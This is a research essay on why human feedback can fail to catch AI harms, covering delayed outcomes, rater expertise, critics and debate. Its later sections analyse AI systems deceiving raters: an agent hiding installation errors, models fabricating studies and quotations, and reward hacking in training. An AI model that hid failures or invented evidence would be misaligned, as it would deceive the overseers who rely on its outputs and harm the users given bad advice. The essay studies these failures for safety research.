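Developers could ask users again after a month, or show raters the outcome before asking for a verdict. This would catch many of the harms described so far. Follow-up works well when the harm happens to an identifiable person within a known time and changes something researchers can measure, such as an exam grade or whether someone is alive. It also needs a comparison group, which doctors lacked during the years they followed patients on encainide and flecainide.

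Larger samples make small effects easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers need about 6,300 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.01, they need about 157,000 per group. Few universities could run a trial of the larger size, but a company with a hundred million users could, if enough of them answered the questions.

Even a follow-up that detects harm may not show which output caused it. Of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, 63 died. About 26 would have died at the placebo group's death rate, but nobody could tell which deaths were the extra 37 or so. A trial of a chatbot would likewise evaluate the chatbot as a whole. Training a reward model usually requires verdicts on individual replies, and a user who feels worse after a year may have read thousands of them. Developers could still use the trial's result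 to choose between two models.

Delay also means that developers have usually replaced a model, and trained its successors on new approvals, by the time results about its harms arrive. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 and published the final version of their paper in 2025. The survey of Character.AI users ran from September 2024 to May 2026. And if nobody knows how long a harm takes to appear, a null result after four weeks can't rule out that the harm will appear later.

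Even a large randomised trial can miss harms to people who don't use the product. Suppose a company gives a job-application tool to half its users and compares their incomes with everyone else's. Those with the tool may gain partly by taking jobs that the others would have got, so the tool could look beneficial even if applicants as a whole were no better off. To detect this, the company would have to give the tool to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. That might work for jobs, but not for a slow change in how a whole country argues about politics.

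Whether an omission looks harmful depends on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. Yet they did no worse than people from the other trial, who had talked to the model only once. The researchers therefore suggest that the emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit rather than made them worse. Without the policy group, the researchers would have missed this possible loss. Similarly, a developer can discover that her chatbot should have mentioned the sister only if she thinks to test a version that does.

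Some harms leave no outcome that anyone could trace. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) begins with the many people who reportedly suffered harmful effects too slight to feel after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. If one of them fell ill twenty years later, a doctor might be unable to tell whether the accident had contributed. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly less inclined to check what they read would present the same difficulty, and no single event would mark when the harm began. Spiekermann counts Shrader-Frechette among those who would assess such effects by theoretical reasoning instead of by what the victims feel. A developer taking this approach would estimate the harm from what she knows about causes, since she could not learn of it from raters or a later survey.

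## Tasks beyond the rater's expertise

Sometimes a rater approves a harmful reply because she can't interpret the evidence of harm, even though all of it is on her screen and none of it is misleading. The original St John's wort reply is a mild case, since a quick search would reveal the danger.

Suppose instead that the patient has taken St John's wort for a year without telling her clinic. Her blood tests kept showing that the warfarin was too weak, so the clinic raised the dose until the results were right. She tells a chatbot all this, and it replies that St John's wort weakens warfarin and that she should stop taking the herb today.

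A lay rater looks up the combination, sees that official advice agrees with the reply, and approves it, as might a general doctor in a hurry. A specialist in anticoagulation, the use of drugs to prevent clots, has the same evidence as the lay rater but would see why the raised dose matters. If the patient stops taking the herb, her drug-processing enzymes will fall back to their usual level over the following weeks, the higher dose will become too strong, and she could bleed. The reply should have told her to call the clinic and have her blood tested.

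### What lay raters miss

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers used the grades to class 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Then 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

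| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They also found the AI answers easier to understand, which may have increased their trust. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a much smaller study with ten lay people and five physicians, found that the ChatGPT answers physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to follow. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, which is very old, and they classed an answer as low in accuracy even if most physicians were merely unsure about it, so not all of the low-accuracy answers were dangerous.

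Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a more encouraging result. They showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an answer was accurate when it was, and only 23% when it wasn't. But no clinician checked which answers were accurate, so the mistakes may have been ones that people without medical training could recognise. Some mistakes were harder to spot than others, with only 11% of participants accepting the wrong answer about heartburn but 36% accepting the wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision.

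Expertise can matter even when a task seems to need no technical knowledge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how crowd workers and experts judged supportive conversations. When the experts called a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker read it as validating or understanding in 48% of conversations, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

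Lay raters who misjudge a task may still agree with one another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed three experts' and five crowd workers' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. One crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average barely correlated with the experts' average (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality rated). Both panels were reliable by the usual tests. They followed different procedures, and the correlations don't show that the experts were right, but the two panels can't both have been measuring how good the summaries were. Larger AI judges agreed more closely with the experts than smaller ones did, but no more closely with the crowd.

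### Potential harm in medical advice

NOHARM is a much more detailed attempt to measure harmful medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and expanded it in 2026. It has 100 cases, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and 1,000 variants of those cases. The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

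A score of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged the potential harm severe. For the raised dose, "test her blood within days" might score 9 and "keep taking the herb" might score 1. The chatbot's reply would avoid the error of commission but still contain a severe error of omission.

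Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools for clinicians. Advice from these systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share may be somewhat too high, because the grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models, so refusing to answer isn't a safe default.

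Omissions are especially hard for lay raters because the text contains nothing suspicious to look up. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a reply that correctly states a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction. Even better-informed judges can notice different gaps. In one case a clinician and an AI judge both called a reply incomplete, but the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge's explanation cited a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

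NOHARM measures what specialists expect to be harmful, not what happened to patients. A panel of cardiologists rating treatments this way in 1987 might well have approved encainide, which was later found to kill some of the people who took it. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes replacing the physicians with a jury of language models. This would make ratings cheaper, but it would also move them one step further from what happened to patients.

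### When experts disagree

The three physicians who rated each NOHARM action mostly agreed. Their scores on the actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

Psychiatrists who rated whole replies did much worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they differed in how much they emphasised immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, and the person's culture.

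Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings hides a disagreement of principle. A reply that gets a 5 from one psychiatrist and a 1 from another averages 3, the same as a reply that both think is mediocre. But some of the disagreement may be about facts, such as whether a blunt instruction to call a crisis line makes a person call or close the chat, and better evidence could help to settle that. With only three raters, the study also can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

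Missing information is another source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians who checked AI answers against written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore help, though these factors explained only about 3% of the variation. The NOHARM researchers filled in missing details and asked about one action at a time, which probably explains some of their raters' better agreement. They also defined agreement fairly generously.

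Experts, too, can respond to things other than the quality of an answer. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, but ratings from a separate group who didn't know showed no significant difference.

### Help from an AI critic

A developer who can't afford a specialist for every reply could give a general rater an AI assistant. The simplest assistant is a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and lists problems for the rater to consider before she gives her verdict. Another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, leaves the weak verdicts as they are and trains a stronger model on them, in the hope that it will learn to judge better than the rater.

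In the case of the raised dose, a critic might quote "stop taking it today" and comment that the clinic set the dose while the patient was taking the herb, so the dose may soon be too high. The rater then has to check that the conversation mentions a raised dose and find out how stopping the herb affects warfarin, but she doesn't have to think of the problem herself.

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a well-known early example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it mainly on code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

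The researchers had a record of the planted bugs, so they could judge reviews without relying on a later reader to notice the bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

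McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic flagged a problem, they asked people to review the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that the first raters had called flawless.

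CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, but more than people working without it. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the improved verdicts would write better code.

A fallible assistant helps some raters more than others. Suppose a rater is wrong with probability *e*. The assistant leads her to correct a share *c* of her wrong answers and to abandon a share *w* of her right ones. Her accuracy then changes by

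$$e\,c-(1-e)\,w.$$

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (*c* = 0.51) and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones (*w* = 0.04). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the same *c* and *w*, the system would have lowered the accuracy of physicians who started out wrong less than about 8% of the time.

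### Debate

Some researchers let a second model answer the critic. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage. One model might argue that the patient can safely stop the herb today, and the other that her warfarin would become too strong. A lay judge who couldn't assess the whole reply might settle this narrower question with a page of drug information.

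In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of these non-experts to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

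| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate made the verdicts more accurate, but random guessing would be right half the time. A developer who trained a model on even the most accurate of these verdicts would reward the false statement in more than a third of cases.

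Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when debate is likely to help. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique without further argument gave nearly all the benefit.

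These experiments did not train models on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one, and then held up much better. Training with a program that had the right answers reached 77.3%. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more.

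### What assistance needs in order to work on harm

All these debate experiments used questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that their results extend to tasks no program can check, and judging harm is often such a task.

An assistant can't warn a rater about a harm nobody has discovered, but it has to notice problems she would miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes medicine safer only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the clinician. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's advice and found that teams combining models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work.

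The rater must also be able to check what the assistant tells her. The claim about the raised dose is short, and she could confirm it in a drug reference. If the danger depended on how six drugs interact in a patient with failing kidneys, a lay rater would probably have to take the critic's word for it, and the critic's verdict would replace hers. The risk would be greater if the assistant were trying to mislead her.

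Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write treatment plans for NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people in Britain and concluded that participants were better off using online searches or their own judgment than a chatbot, although such models do very well on medical exams. The chatbots in that trial were much older than GPT-5.4.

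People can also be too willing to accept bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones.

A debate might show a lay judge why the psychiatrists disagreed about suicide. She could learn that one reply does more to keep a person talking and another does more to get that person to a hospital. But neither debater could give her a fact that settled which mattered more.

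### What a machine could check

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that few people could follow, and a program called Lean confirmed some of them. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can then trust the result without understanding the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

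No such proof could show that the advice to stop the herb harmed the patient, but people or machines could check some parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reply doesn't mention a blood test | Read the text | Almost nothing |
| Stopping the herb strengthens warfarin | Consult a drug database | Whether the database is right and complete |
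| Her warfarin became too strong | Test her blood | Whether stopping the herb was the cause |
| She bled, and otherwise wouldn't have | Examine her, and study similar patients | What would have happened to her |
| The bleed outweighs any benefit | Ask her what she cares about | How to compare the two, and whether her wishes settle it |

A program can read answers in place of human raters. The one that grades answers for NOHARM agreed with physicians about whether an answer contained each listed action roughly as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But specialists scored the actions on that list, so the program checks an answer against earlier human judgments. Lean, by contrast, can check whether a step in a proof is valid without a panel's opinion.

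On the day of the reply, the claim is mostly a forecast. Suppose the patient has a 3% chance of a bleed that would lower her welfare by 40 points. The expected harm is 1.2 points. A machine could check that multiplication, or the much longer calculations that Richens and colleagues' formula would require. It couldn't confirm the 3% without evidence about patients, or the 40 without some account of what makes her life go well.

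A developer could avoid these difficulties by defining a harmful reply as one that contradicts the drug database. A machine could apply this definition without error. But if the database contained only the rule that people on warfarin must not take St John's wort, the advice to stop the herb today would not count as harmful.

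## Raters who are deceived

Suppose the chatbot adds a sentence to its reply about St John's wort: "A 2021 safety review of 2,300 patients found that the herb does not affect warfarin." No such review exists. This time the rater is careful. She knows that herbs can interfere with medicines, looks for evidence about this one, and gives the review the weight a real one would deserve. She approves the reply, and the patient still gets a clot.

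The rater's standards are sound, but her evidence is false. *Deception* here means giving a rater false or selective evidence, so that the usual standards yield a wrong verdict. The chatbot could also deceive her by searching the web and leaving out the warnings it found. Or it could cite genuine studies, but only of people who took the herb and no other medicines, in which case every sentence in its reply could be true. Manipulation is different because it would change what she wants, whom she trusts or how she judges.

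More expertise would help only if it gave the rater an independent way to check the claim. A pharmacist would distrust the invented review because she already knows about warfarin, but she might accept a similar one about a drug that came out last month. Adding more raters wouldn't help much either, since a hundred raters would all read the same sentence and tend to make the same mistake.

### Deception without intent

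An AI system can deceive raters without intending to. In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's feedback. As *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts, the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluator believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

In this kind of training, the system tries out movements, and the ones the evaluator approves become more frequent. From the evaluator's angle, a hand in front of the ball looked like a hand around it, and the first is presumably much easier to achieve. The system need not represent the evaluator or plan to fool her for this to happen. A chatbot could come to invent safety reviews in the same way, if replies that cite reviews win more comparisons and raters rarely check whether the reviews exist.

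Some researchers make intention part of the definition of deception. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead requires only that an AI systematically induce false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The choice of definition affects where a developer looks for the problem. If she searched the robot hand's software for a plan to deceive, she would probably find nothing, but a second camera would show her the gap between the hand and the ball.

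### How an outcome looks and how it is

Lang and colleagues build a mathematical model of what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. An AI system acts, and the world passes through a sequence of states, written *s*. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the *true return*, *G*(*s*). The rater doesn't see *s*. She sees observations, *O*(*s*), such as the text of a reply or the messages in a log. From these she forms a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced what she saw. She then values the outcome at the average return she expects under that belief:

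$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Let the return be the change in the warfarin patient's welfare compared with no reply. It was −30 with the clot and would have been +5 without one. Suppose a careful rater reads the original reply and thinks a clot is as likely as not. She then estimates the reply's return at 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 5 = −12.5, so she prefers a refusal, which has a return of 0. After reading the invented review, she puts the chance of a clot at 2%. Her estimate rises to about +4.3 and she now prefers the reply, although its true return for this patient is still −30.

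The model defines two errors, one for outcomes that look better than they are and one for outcomes that look worse:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

The first is the *overestimation error* and the second the *underestimation error*. The invented review raises the overestimation error from 17.5 to 34.3.

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the rater picks one of two outcomes depends on the gap between them, but the gap is now in *G*<sub>obs</sub> because she can judge only what she observes. A reward model that fits her choices perfectly therefore learns how good outcomes look to her. Let *J*(π) be the average true return when the AI system follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) be the average *G*<sub>obs</sub> under the same policy. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with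 unlimited comparisons favours whichever policy has the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>.

This result assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that the rater correctly works out expected returns from her beliefs and makes only random errors when choosing. Real people don't do this. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

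The rater also doesn't know which policy produced what she sees. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J*. She would know, for instance, how often the chatbot makes up reviews, and would discount its reviews accordingly. In practice the policy changes during training, so a level of trust that was reasonable at the start can become too high.

Lang and colleagues set aside cases where the AI system reports its own results, such as a system that manages a person's savings and falsely tells her they are growing. The invented review is closer to these cases than to a hidden log message. It fits the definitions only if we count the text of the reply among the events the rater observes.

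### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let π\* be a policy with the highest true return, and let π<sub>obs</sub> be a policy that RLHF would select. Lang and colleagues define two ways π<sub>obs</sub> can go wrong relative to π\*.

- *Deceptive inflation*: π<sub>obs</sub> has a higher average overestimation error than π\*, and it looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification*: π<sub>obs</sub> has a lower average underestimation error than π\*, and it is truly worse.

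They prove that if π\* doesn't look best to the rater and π<sub>obs</sub> isn't truly best, then π<sub>obs</sub> must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A short argument explains why. For any outcome, the difference between how it looks and how it is equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's outcomes gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi),$$

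where the bars mark averages. Compared with π\*, the policy π<sub>obs</sub> looks better and is worse. So the error terms must have moved in its favour, which means that average overestimation went up or average underestimation went down. The first case is deceptive inflation, and the second is overjustification.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take up time or space needed for something more useful. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the time discussing what to do next. If she spends the whole hour proving how hard she worked, her adviser learns more about last week, but she gets no advice. A chatbot that fills its replies with evidence of its own diligence may similarly leave less room for the warning the patient needs.

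The theorem applies only where the policy that looks best to the rater isn't actually the best, and it doesn't establish how often that happens. Overestimation can also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the rater overestimates a policy that is still the best one available. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

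### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computation. If it tries, it can leave error messages visible or add a command that suppresses them. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but if the installation fails with its errors suppressed, the log looks as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

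Stopping is worth 1 and a successful installation is worth 11. A visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −5 if the rater's dislike of concealment subtracts one more point. The crucial number is her suspicion, the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The table gives averages for each option, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True return | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
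|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, errors visible | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Try, errors hidden | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Try, errors hidden | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

In one case, installation works half the time and the rater is 50% suspicious. When a hidden attempt fails, she sees only the message about the drivers. She thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5), so she values the outcome at −2 when its true value is −5. She overestimates by 3 points in half of all attempts, or 1.5 on average, and the hidden attempt looks better than the honest one. RLHF therefore selects the hidden attempt, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

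A rater who is suspicious enough prevents this. With these numbers, the honest attempt looks better to her once her suspicion exceeds five sixths. Lang and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents on an artificial rater's choices, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at the point the formula predicted.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't help when installation works only a tenth of the time. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping always produces the ambiguous log, which the rater may read as a hidden failure. A hidden attempt produces that log only when it fails, and otherwise the log shows a success. Hiding therefore looks better to the rater than stopping, however suspicious she is. At 90% suspicion, RLHF selects the visible attempt. This is the overjustification case, in which the agent tries something that will probably fail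 to avoid being suspected of having tried it in secret.

In another example, an agent can mislead a rater by doing nothing. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work, which installs without leaving a message unless something goes wrong. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 points. If the rater is 90% sure that a log with no message about NumPy means it was installed, an agent that skips it still gets credit for 4.5 points. If she is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. When the installation works half the time and a long log takes one point off the score, the agent switches to the long log once her confidence falls below 30%.

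### What a developer can recover from the rater's beliefs

If the problem is that developers treat a verdict on what the rater saw as a verdict on what happened, they could try to correct for it. A developer who knew that the rater believed the robot hand had grasped the object could treat the approval as approval of a grasp, not of the hand's actual movement.

Lang and colleagues work out how far this can go. Even with the rater's beliefs known exactly and unlimited comparisons, her choices can't distinguish the true return *G* from any alternative of the form *G* + *G′* + *c*. Here *c* is a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy, and *G′* is any change that comes from assigning different rewards to states and satisfies

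$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

In other words, *G′* raises the value of some possibilities and lowers others so that they cancel out in the rater's mind.

This happens in the CUDA example. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and both versions are truly worth 11. Suppose the rater sees this log and thinks the two equally likely. From her choices, a developer could infer only that the two values average 11. Values of 1 for success without suppression and 21 for success with it would fit those choices equally well. A developer who inferred these values would train the agent to hide its errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

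In the NumPy example, the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because under their theory the return was still ambiguous in that case.

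When no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the return. But those beliefs are hard to find out. They differ between people, and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. They also shift easily. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. A developer who changed the introduction to a rating task might therefore have to estimate the raters' beliefs again.

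*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* makes the approach somewhat more realistic. It describes a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks various features are present, instead of by a probability for every possible history. For example, a programmer might believe that some code is correct and secure, but be wrong about its security because she overlooked a vulnerability. The paper also doesn't require an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A model can be good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that fits her true beliefs. The work is theoretical, so it remains to be seen whether anyone can build such a model for real raters.

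Developers could also change what raters see. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive verdicts based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. For the CUDA agent, this would mean showing some raters the commands as well as the log. They also suggest letting raters question the AI system, but then someone has to make sure that it answers truthfully. The SmartVault thought experiment was designed to illustrate this difficulty.

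*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for verdicts after the fact. People are less uncertain about outcomes they have already experienced than about future ones, so their opinions of past outcomes are harder to influence. The warfarin patient might believe the invented review on the first day, but a month later she would know if she had had a clot. She might still be persuaded that something else had caused it.

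### Testing the idea on hurried raters

None of this shows that real language models learn to mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test that directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which.

One task was to answer questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The researchers hired 35 raters online and screened them. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it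 at an ordinary speed.

The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers checked the programs against an average of 34 tests each.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had written only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

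| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in the mix of right and wrong answers.

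In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

The raters' explanations suggest that training had made the models better at misleading them. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. When asked how open access affects academic publishers, it produced official-looking quotations full of figures, much like the invented safety review, and a rater agreed with it because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely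 on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The rater rejected the earlier model's program for the same problem, which passed 58.3%.

### What the experiment left out

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result came from flaws in the training set-up. They had planned to build on the experiment, but went through the code after noticing that their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

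In the question-answering task, the reward models scored arguments about a story without receiving the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals and found that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

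They repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at around 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate raters who don't have time to check long documents. They pointed out that many developers outside the largest companies also have to shorten their inputs, and that nobody had told or trained the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its set-up as standard practice and never mentions these choices. Their objection is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists what the reward models received and the passage isn't on the list, but few readers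 would notice the omission.

The reply is right that hurried raters can't check everything, but the raters in the study could look things up in the passage, whereas the reward models had nothing to look things up in. The reply also gives no reason why the model being trained should lack the information it needed to answer. A fair test of whether RLHF favours persuasion over truth has to give the model a chance to learn the truth.

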